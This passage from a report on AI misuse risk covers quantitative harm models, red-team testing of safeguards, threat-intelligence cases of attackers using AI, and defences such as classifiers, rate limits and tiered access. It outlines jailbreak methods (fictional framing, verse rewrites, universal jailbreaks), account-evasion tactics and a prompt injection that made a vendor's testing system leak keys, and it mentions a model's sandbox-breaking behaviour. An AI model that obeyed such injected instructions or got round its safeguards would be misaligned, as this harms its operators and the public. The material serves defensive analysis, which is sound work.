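| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

To count the gangs, the researchers assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations, and that 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They multiplied the 200 by the share that attacks companies of this size, the share that both steals and encrypts data, and the share that gets in through a software flaw, which left about ten gangs. They estimated 150 attempts a year from the gang's working hours, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep the gang together. They chose 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

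They estimated the success rate by breaking the attack into steps, using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its software, then a 70% chance of gaining administrator access, and so on. It must complete every step, so multiplying the probabilities of the nine uncertain steps gives a 6.4% chance of success. The expected harm is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

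To estimate what difference AI makes, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers told experts the hardest task an AI system could complete, then asked questions such as how many gangs with that system would attempt the attack and how often they would get in. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

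The work was slow because each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for one scenario. Of 43 experts invited, nine agreed, and they covered only the ransomware attack on smaller companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists and had one human expert check for implausible values. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses rather than one figure.

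In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The amateur invoice fraud had the largest proportional increase. Losses rose significantly further in a second set of estimates, which assumed an AI system able to complete every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so the second set is probably the better guide to the present. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

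The count of seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. In the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies, part of the apparent fall in risk may come from how the language model expresses uncertainty. The simulated experts predicted that AI would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

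When humans and experts simulated by a language model estimated the same scenario, their probabilities differed by 6% on average. But the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and say the results are better suited to comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first.

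The model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders don't respond. The researchers suggest multiplying its result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they didn't estimate that chance.

### A safety case for safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about measuring how well safeguards keep actors out. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help cause the harm. Once the model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, which relies on the safeguards.

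Clymer and colleagues wrote a control case for an imaginary developer. Its central claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The actors are novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

First, experts write a set of requests that such a person would need the assistant to answer. A red team (people paid to attack the system as an opponent would) then tries to get answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer doesn't ban anybody during the main test. When a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds to the recorded time however long a real user would need to get a new account, which a separate team has measured. The result is a curve showing how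 much time an actor must spend on evasion to get a given number of answers.

The developer then works out how many people would put up with the delay. The risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time different actors are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. This is the earlier harm formula with the success rate averaged over patient and impatient actors. The developer calculates *R* with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the marginal risk.

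Suppose 100 actors each make one attempt a year, and 80 give up after 30 days while 20 continue for 90. Without an assistant, the impatient actors never succeed and the patient ones each have a 0.5% chance, which gives an expected 0.1 successes a year. With an unprotected assistant, the chances rise to 1% for the impatient actors and 5% for the patient ones, which gives 1.8. If safeguards make everything take three times as long, the patient actors get only as far in 90 days as they would have in 30 with an unprotected assistant, so their chance is 1%. The impatient actors have almost no chance. The total falls to about 0.2 successes a year, so the assistant adds about 0.1 instead of 1.7.

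The safeguards in this example only have to take more time to break than most actors are willing to spend. But if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a simple method that works on any request, that delay disappears for everyone. So in Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps testing after release and fixes any serious weakness within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The argument fails for harms that somebody could cause in a few days.

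The example is a demonstration that involves no real product, and the researchers call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but say that a developer can choose versions that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, so safeguards discourage nobody from trying. Much of the supporting evidence is expert judgement, including judgements about motive. For instance, the researchers dismiss the possibility that somebody has tampered with the training data because they judge that nobody who might do so would want to help novices develop pathogens.

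### Actors who don't want money

The decision rule fits sellers and fraudsters better than people driven by ideology, grievance or a wish for notoriety. A fanatic may value success as much as other people would value $1 million. With the improved checks described earlier, such a person would still go ahead if the chance of success were above 0.13%, and adding a few hundred dollars to the cost would make almost no difference. Someone who wants notoriety may even see getting caught and punished as part of the reward.

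One reply is that these people still have limited money, time and skill. A person with $600 cannot make an attempt that costs $800, however much they want to. The approach taken by Clymer and colleagues has an advantage here, because it models how long actors will persist without assigning a monetary value to what they want. But the figures for persistence would come from a survey of experts, who may know little about how an angry or fanatical person reacts to a month of failed jailbreaks. Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues measured this reaction.

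A developer can therefore use the rule to predict what commercial actors will do, but it should assume that the other actors will try, and work out what they could achieve. In the register for the shopping assistant, the abusive former partner is one of these other actors. Making an attempt more difficult or expensive may not deter this person, so the assistant has to be able to withhold the address even from someone who keeps trying.

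### Catastrophes with no track record

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly for attacks that have never happened. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. The developer has to estimate the new number of attempts directly.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), notes that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. However, such a limit is often too high to be reassuring. If an event has a constant yearly rate and hasn't happened in 30 years, the rate could still be as high as about once in ten years (the usual 95% limit is three divided by the number of years). If the event would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected loss could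 be anywhere from almost nothing to $1 billion a year. The limit also applies only to the past, when attackers did not have today's AI.

Averages can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. Twenty frauds of $50,000 a year and a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $10 billion disaster both have an expected cost of $1 million a year, but a company can compensate the victims of the frauds and might not survive the disaster. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. The US aviation regulator sets a limit of this kind, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

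Breaking a catastrophe into steps also helps, because there may be evidence about some of the steps even if nobody has completed all of them. For example, a laboratory study can measure whether a model helps students with a harmless procedure similar to one that a bioterrorist would need. Estimates of how many people want to be bioterrorists will still rest on judgement. For the worst harms, it therefore makes sense for developers to act on evidence that a model could help, without waiting for a reliable estimate of how often people would ask it to.

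### Guesses that look like measurements

A figure such as $102 million a year is less precise than it looks. Changing only the number of gangs, from the low estimate of one to the high estimate of 40, moves it from about $10 million to about $410 million. Some of the links between benchmarks and real attacks are also weak. The researchers had no test of ransom negotiation, so they used Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang could encrypt its victim's files. One of their nine experts gave an estimate for gangs using AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias in experts' estimates much like the "TV news effect" that Casey noticed.

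Defenders of quantitative models reply that verbal forecasts also involve hidden guesses. Two people can agree that AI will "significantly" increase fraud even if one expects a rise of 20% and the other a tenfold increase. Murray and colleagues argue in the methodology paper that using numbers makes such disagreements visible and makes it possible to discover mistakes. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses hardly change, its makers know they have to revise it.

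Researchers can also roughly check numerical estimates against independent data. In the ransomware example, they calculated what all such criminals would earn if each earned as much as the members of the ten gangs they used. The total was about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million in ransoms that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is some evidence that the ransom estimates are about the right size, but errors in two factors could cancel out, and the comparison doesn't test the estimates of what AI adds.

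The reply is convincing as long as each number is reported with its range. Broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten, can help avoid false precision. Wisakanto and colleagues use them in a method that Murray and colleagues discuss. A developer can also check whether a decision would change anywhere within the range. With the improved checks, the fake-shop group breaks even at a 13% chance of success. If testers put the chance between 2% and 8%, they can disagree about the exact figure and still expect the group to give up. If they put it between 5% and 25%, the developer can't tell whether the group will give up, and should run more tests or strengthen the checks before relying on that.

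## People who use AI to do harm

Once a model is in use, its developer can study who misuses it, and several AI companies publish reports on the accounts they ban. Anthropic's unusually broad report of September 2026 describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and dating fraud to missile design. In all but one case, the actors used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos.

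### What the actors wanted

The table gives one example of each main kind of actor in the report.

| Actor | What it wanted | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State espionage service | Other governments' secrets | A Russian-speaking actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 | Stole mail from at least eight organisations |
| Criminals | Money | A Chinese app studio whose dating apps passed off AI personas as people | The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
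| Spyware vendor | Sales, probably to customers in the Gulf | An account that Anthropic ties to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance firm | Anthropic banned the account while the product was still a pilot |
| Propaganda body | Public opinion that favours its state | Three Iranian state institutions | Channels close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread some of the material |
| Politically motivated individual | To expose supporters of a political movement | A French-speaking hacker who attacked European parties and media | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
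| Rival developer | Claude's abilities at a lower cost | Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models | Collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude |

Some actors belong in two rows. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and took whichever political side its customers paid for. The agency wanted fees and the customers wanted influence. Intel's analysts were surprised by this kind of split between an organisation's motive and those of the people it hires. In Kenya, one person used the same template to praise an energy minister and to advertise shops. A developer looking only for committed propagandists would miss both the agency and the person in Kenya.

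In other cases the motive was unclear. Anthropic investigated five sets of biologists whose research could have led to either medicines or weapons, and it does not assert that any of them meant harm. One researcher, who was redesigning toxins for a national programme, told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The researcher may have been working on a weapon, or may only have wanted to protect unpublished work. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A developer has to decide what to allow people like these to do without knowing their motives.

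### Russian spies and the ShinyHunters

Anthropic considers GTG-20006's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and public reporting links the actor to a hacking group called Midnight Blizzard. Most of its targets were connected to the war in Ukraine, including Ukrainian officials and soldiers, European ministries, and companies that make drones or drone parts. After stealing the software for a drone's vision system, the actor spent several days working out how the product was designed and who supplied its components. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, and took a particular interest in guests with connections to Ukraine. The actor also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa, which does not fit this pattern.

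AI agents did much of the routine work, such as preparing fraudulent emails and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to adjust the automated procedures.

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The suspected affiliates Anthropic caught used their own tools and seemed to have little to do with each other, although the company concluded that they belonged to the same overall operation. They wanted anything they could sell or use for extortion. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for login credentials that developers had left inside by accident, so the victims were in effect whoever had made that mistake.

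In one break-in, an affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Affiliates took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. An attacker in the same cluster of cases claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies while extorting them. The attackers were not always careful. One French-speaking operator left parts of their own infrastructure exposed and gave their online shop for stolen card details a web address that imitated the French national police.

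The spies and the thieves used AI for similar tasks, but a developer should expect them to respond differently to obstacles. The thieves picked victims who were easy to rob, so the profit calculation in the previous section describes them fairly well, and a company that removes its exposed credentials has a good chance of avoiding them. The Russian spies wanted information that only certain people had, and they were willing to go through hotel networks to reach those people indirectly. Making one route harder would probably have led them to look for another.

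### Companies that copy a rival's model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This is a normal way to make a cheaper model when the teacher's owner agrees. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it covertly, using thousands of accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment details. Anthropic published totals for five of the companies.

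| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to how intense each campaign was. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day. Moonshot averaged about 250,000, if its campaign lasted the full three months. The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax apparently set up a shell company that sold access to American models so it could collect such records itself.

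Distillation is an unusual kind of misuse because the harm comes from the whole collection of answers, each of which may be harmless. The student model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that these abilities can include dangerous ones in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges hardly mention either subject. Moonshot and DeepSeek also misled some of their own customers by secretly forwarding their requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work. One Moonshot customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent an American company surveillance data about a person they were tracking.

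People who want to misuse AI can switch to models with weaker safeguards, as Zhipu did. The company first tried to copy hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. Anthropic's defences worked, but one effect was to move the problem to a competitor.

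These are one company's accusations against its rivals, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. They have some outside support. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week. But in February, Google (2026) had described frequent attempts by private companies "all over the world" to copy its models, so a register that listed only Chinese laboratories would be too narrow.

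### A study of 832 banned accounts

Notable cases can't show what is typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, examined 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts were chosen because Anthropic had recorded their activity in enough detail to match it with techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so they were not a random sample. An account banned after two crude requests would probably not have qualified.

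Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) asked for help developing malware. Far fewer used Claude during a live break-in, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Unlike the earlier formula for expected harm, the score doesn't fall to zero when one term does. They wanted it to register, for example, somebody who has built working malware but hasn't yet used it on anyone. The score is therefore a guide to who deserves attention, and an account that scores 60 doesn't necessarily do twice as much damage as one that scores 30.

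Accounts rated medium risk or higher made up 33.5% of the sample in the first six months and 56.1% in the second. The researchers concede that better detection may explain part of this rise. Requests connected with finding user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, and those connected with automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for help building attack tools fell by 12%. This suggests a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but the changes look too small to explain the whole rise in ratings. The risk score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers, so any improvement to those during the year could have affected it. The share of higher-risk accounts would also rise if fewer low-risk users were banned, even if the number of higher-risk accounts stayed the same.

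The most useful finding for planners is that actors' technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of their score. Sophistication was originally one component of the score, so the researchers removed it and compared it with what was left. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of different techniques an actor used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27. It also didn't matter whether people used the chatbot, the programming interface or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which 80% of them had misused.

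How the actors used the model did matter. The 54 accounts used to move through victims' networks with Claude's help had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The study singles out only one actor with the maximum score of 100, an espionage group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors. Unlike them, it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

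The study probably understates the importance of skill, because everybody in its sample got caught. If the most skilled actors are better at avoiding detection, they are missing from the data, which makes the link between skill and danger look weaker. The study also has no comparable figures from before AI agents, so it can't show how much the link has weakened. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that developers can't use skill to judge how dangerous somebody is once they have caught them.

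### Working out who is behind an operation

Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of an amateur. The French-speaking hacker in the table worked alone, but built a search engine for tens of millions of records, including stolen health identifiers, that let anyone look up a movement's supporters by name. A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and discovered previously unknown flaws in a major security product. An investigator going by the quality of the work would probably have pictured a large, experienced team in both cases.

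Carelessness is also an unreliable sign that someone is an amateur. Staff of the Iranian propaganda institutions were professionals working for a state, yet they hid their location to open accounts, then told Claude where they worked and had it produce documents with official branding.

What an actor takes and what it does next are more informative. GTG-20006, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking hacker all stole large amounts of data, but GTG-20006, the Russian actor, studied a drone, the affiliates demanded money, and the hacker published names. A defender often learns this only after the theft. An AI company may find out sooner, because it can see people planning and read their instructions.

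A developer compiling a register can find suspects by asking who benefits, but the answer doesn't establish who is responsible. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to mass-produce fake news that favoured the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Anthropic found no evidence that the party had directed or paid for it. Actors also exploit the same reasoning to mislead people. In an operation that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates, somebody used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations, where a listener asking who stood to gain would have thought of Sudanese victims.

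This affects the ratings in the shopping assistant's register, where the rival seller has a capability of 2 out of 10. The team should rate the seller as a person with an AI agent, although a 2 may be fair for someone writing fake reviews by hand. The team should then rely more on intent and targeting to tell actors apart.

Anthropic argues that the main difference between states and other attackers is now intent rather than sophistication. That seems too strong. The Russian actor had tools for breaking into phones and kept up operations against more than 20 organisations, several of them well defended. A state can also pay people for years and protect them from arrest, and an AI model provides neither. Anthropic also gives no measurement of what the same people could have done without Claude.

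### Google's and OpenAI's findings

Google's reports describe a similar spread of capability. The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of its Gemini models and of other companies' tools. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, highlights a campaign to steal login details, which the attackers planned, built and ran in less than six hours using an AI coding chatbot. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies them as a group called TeamPCP. It also mentions a North Korean group that uses AI to support cryptocurrency theft, so a financial motive doesn't rule out a state.

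In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of attackers using ready-made agent software designed for security testing. With such software, attackers don't have to build what the espionage group of November 2025 built. The tracker's next edition, in November, was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" and described attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had found criminals and propagandists adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones.

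Progress in propaganda looks slower. Mitchell reports that Google found AI had made influence campaigns more productive, for example at translating and inventing personas, but had not produced a major leap. Google also had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live campaign. Anthropic found a case close to this, in which people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his posts, and hold live conversations with his contacts. The two companies' findings may be consistent, because Anthropic could not establish how much genuine engagement the campaign attracted. It placed the campaign in Category Two on a scale that runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Most of the propaganda in Anthropic's nine cases drew little or no response from real people.

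OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, includes a more successful campaign. It describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The centre's local employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing they were working for Russians, so a developer would have found no harmful motive on their part, even though their employer had one.

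OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, the highest rating it had given any campaign it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the rating is weak evidence that AI made the campaign more effective, because the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and the centre's employees seem to have produced much of its published material themselves. The campaign might have reached nearly as many people without AI.

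### What the companies cannot see

Like other threat intelligence, these reports cover only actors that somebody noticed, and the companies choose which cases to publish. Detection sometimes depends on luck. Outsiders told Anthropic about two of the nine influence operations it reported. One tip came from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other came from OpenAI. Other operations may well have gone unnoticed because nobody sent a tip.

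A company may also see only part of an operation it detects. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that actors may use different AI models at different stages. The Chinese dating-app studio used Claude for its personas' conversations and other companies' models to make pictures and suggest replies to its human workers. With influence operations, Anthropic sees the preparation but has to rely on public sources to learn what happens to the material after it leaves Claude. Actors' own accounts are not much help, since people who report to a boss or a customer have reason to exaggerate. The makers of a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics had a dashboard showing millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure.

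The companies also have their own interests. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, notes that Anthropic published its report while preparing to sell shares to the public. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed accounts, probably Chinese, that claimed data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had a reason to publicise that campaign in particular. These interests don't make the findings false, but they could affect which cases the public hears about. Agreement between the companies is also weaker evidence than it would be if they worked separately, because they exchange tips and information about the same actors.

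The largest gap concerns models that people run on their own machines. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but did not stop the surveillance. Anthropic could describe this case only because the consultant had used Claude for the engineering. Someone who used a downloaded model from the start would leave no evidence in the three companies' records. If the companies' next reports contain fewer criminals, some may have given up and others may have switched to their own models, but nobody could tell from those records how many did each.

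## Blocking, detecting and deterring harmful users

A developer can discourage misuse by changing the terms of the attacker's decision rule, under which an attempt is worthwhile when *pV* − *C* − *qL* is above zero. Refusals and classifiers reduce *p*, the chance of success. Rate limits and identity checks raise *C*, the effort and expense of trying. Monitoring raises *q*, the chance of getting caught, and the police and the courts can raise *L*, the penalty. Tiered access gives stronger or less restricted capabilities only to users who have passed checks, so most people never have an opportunity to weigh up.

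### Refusals and classifiers

Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, or filter its inputs and outputs. Rescorla (2026) says in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that both methods are imperfect, partly because users can write anything and models can respond differently to the same words.

A trained refusal depends on how the model interprets a request, and the user chooses the wording. In Rescorla's example, the user introduces a character in a novel, a very convincing employee of a ticket company, and then asks for the email he writes to get a customer's card details. The result is a usable phishing email. Other researchers got past refusals by rewriting forbidden requests as verse.

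Some users lie, for example about having permission to attack a network. A security tester who does have the owner's permission makes much the same requests as a criminal, and the model usually can't check with the owner. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, a less capable model, so more capable models aren't necessarily less prone to this mistake.

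Classifiers add a second obstacle, since a story that persuades the main model still has to get past them. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will therefore usually get an answer to one of these requests rather than to a dangerous one. A universal jailbreak would defeat the margin as well. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, but thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

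Within days of the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic's tests also showed that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore did little to hinder an attacker who had one of those models, and programmers found that Fable blocked more of their routine coding and debugging.

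*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, a weaker model responds instead. Opus 4.8 handles blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles blocked biology requests. The classifier therefore reduces an attacker's chance of success only to whatever the weaker model allows, which may be well above zero. This is reasonable if the weaker model has its own safeguards and adds little marginal risk, and it makes mistaken blocks less annoying for other users.

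### Making attempts more expensive

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given period. It hardly affects somebody who needs only one answer, but it slows down anyone who needs many, such as a company copying a rival's model or an attacker looking for a jailbreak by trial and error.

These users respond by spreading their requests over many accounts. Rescorla notes that companies copying models also hide where their queries come from and mix them with innocuous ones. The volume of ordinary traffic also makes them harder to detect. OpenAI reportedly served more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude averaged about 1.6 million a day, which would be less than 0.1% of traffic on that scale.

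Rate limits work better when extra accounts are expensive. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of an attacker's attempts, and the developer closes each account after five attempts. Each account then gives the attacker a 4.9% chance of at least one success, so the attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. If an account costs $10 to open, the attacker spends about $200. If an identity check raises the price of an account to $200, the attacker spends about $4,000, even though the classifier is no more accurate. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and an attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak pays this cost only once.

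Some criminals already know how to defeat identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, whose bots opened accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. The bots used home internet connections and disguised browsers, paid services to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and completed the identity checks automatically. The actor then kept the verified accounts for later use.

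GTG-50020 also sent victims to imitation verification sites that relayed everything to the real ones. The victim completed a genuine identity check, and the actor captured the documents and took over the verified session. Closer inspection of the documents would not have revealed the fraud, because they were genuine and their owner had submitted them.

### The stolen key

Checks on new customers don't stop an attacker who takes over an existing customer's access, because anyone who holds a company's API key looks like that company to the AI developer. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from several of their victims, including the key mentioned earlier that stayed in use for about three weeks. Anthropic reports that during that time the attackers compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued their attacks on a nonprofit and worked on an online shop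 for stolen card data.

A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the victim's expense, and the activity looks like the victim's. In the decision rule, a stolen key reduces both *C* and *q*. It also makes bans less useful, because closing the account cuts off an innocent customer while the thief moves on to another key. The French-speaking hacker who attacked European parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker's software searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and rotated between them, so its requests blended in with the owners'.

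A change in how a key is used is probably the developer's best clue that it has been stolen. If a retailer has used its key for months to summarise invoices and the key is then used to scan foreign networks, the developer should contact the retailer. Customers can limit the damage by capping what each key may spend and replacing keys regularly. Anthropic advises them to protect AI keys as seriously as the credentials for their live systems.

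### Tiered access

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing exploits. Organisations that want the model for beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. A criminal who wants these abilities therefore has to get past Fable's classifiers or deceive the people who vet applications for Mythos.

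Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed, according to Pogorelec. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without open-ended access to the model.

OpenAI has a similar system for cybersecurity. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the available version to defensive uses and planned to open up more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders (ITmedia NEWS, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*, 2026). In November it introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the restriction to fears that malicious users could use the model to make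 cyberattacks much more powerful. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which gives some protection if an approved user makes a mistake or is dishonest.

Policy researchers call the general strategy differential access. It aims to keep a capability from attackers and to get it to defenders first. The developer promotes access to low-risk capabilities as widely as possible. For riskier ones, it vets users and controls which functions each may use. It gives only a few closely monitored organisations access to the most dangerous capabilities.

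Which defenders should get access first depends on how much society relies on them and how safely they can handle the capability. A major software supplier usually meets both criteria. A small hospital is just as important to the people nearby but may have nobody who can run such a tool or protect it from theft, so the developer might do better to offer it a managed service. Refusing everybody is also risky, because attackers may get similar capabilities from open or stolen models while defenders have none.

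Vetting is difficult because some attackers have good credentials. Anthropic found that one of the undergraduates in the Changsha group had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job at another. The attacker who claimed to have collected rewards for reporting flaws to companies while extorting them could have cited those rewards in an application.

Criminals can also target organisations that already have access, so every organisation a developer approves is another place from which somebody could steal it. Anthropic reports groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One actor, GTG-50020, planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and got the system to reveal the keys it held. The actor then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more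 than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

### Monitoring and bans

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles misuse of its deployed models. The company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is responsible if the evidence allows, disrupts the activity by banning the accounts, and uses the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Where relevant, it also shares the findings with governments, other investigators and the public.

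Detection draws on automated tools, enforcement staff, tips from partners and public information. A pattern is often easier to judge than a single request. Anyone could ask how a company's login page works, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for asking about the login pages of forty embassies. Investigators then read the activity to work out what the person was doing and how.

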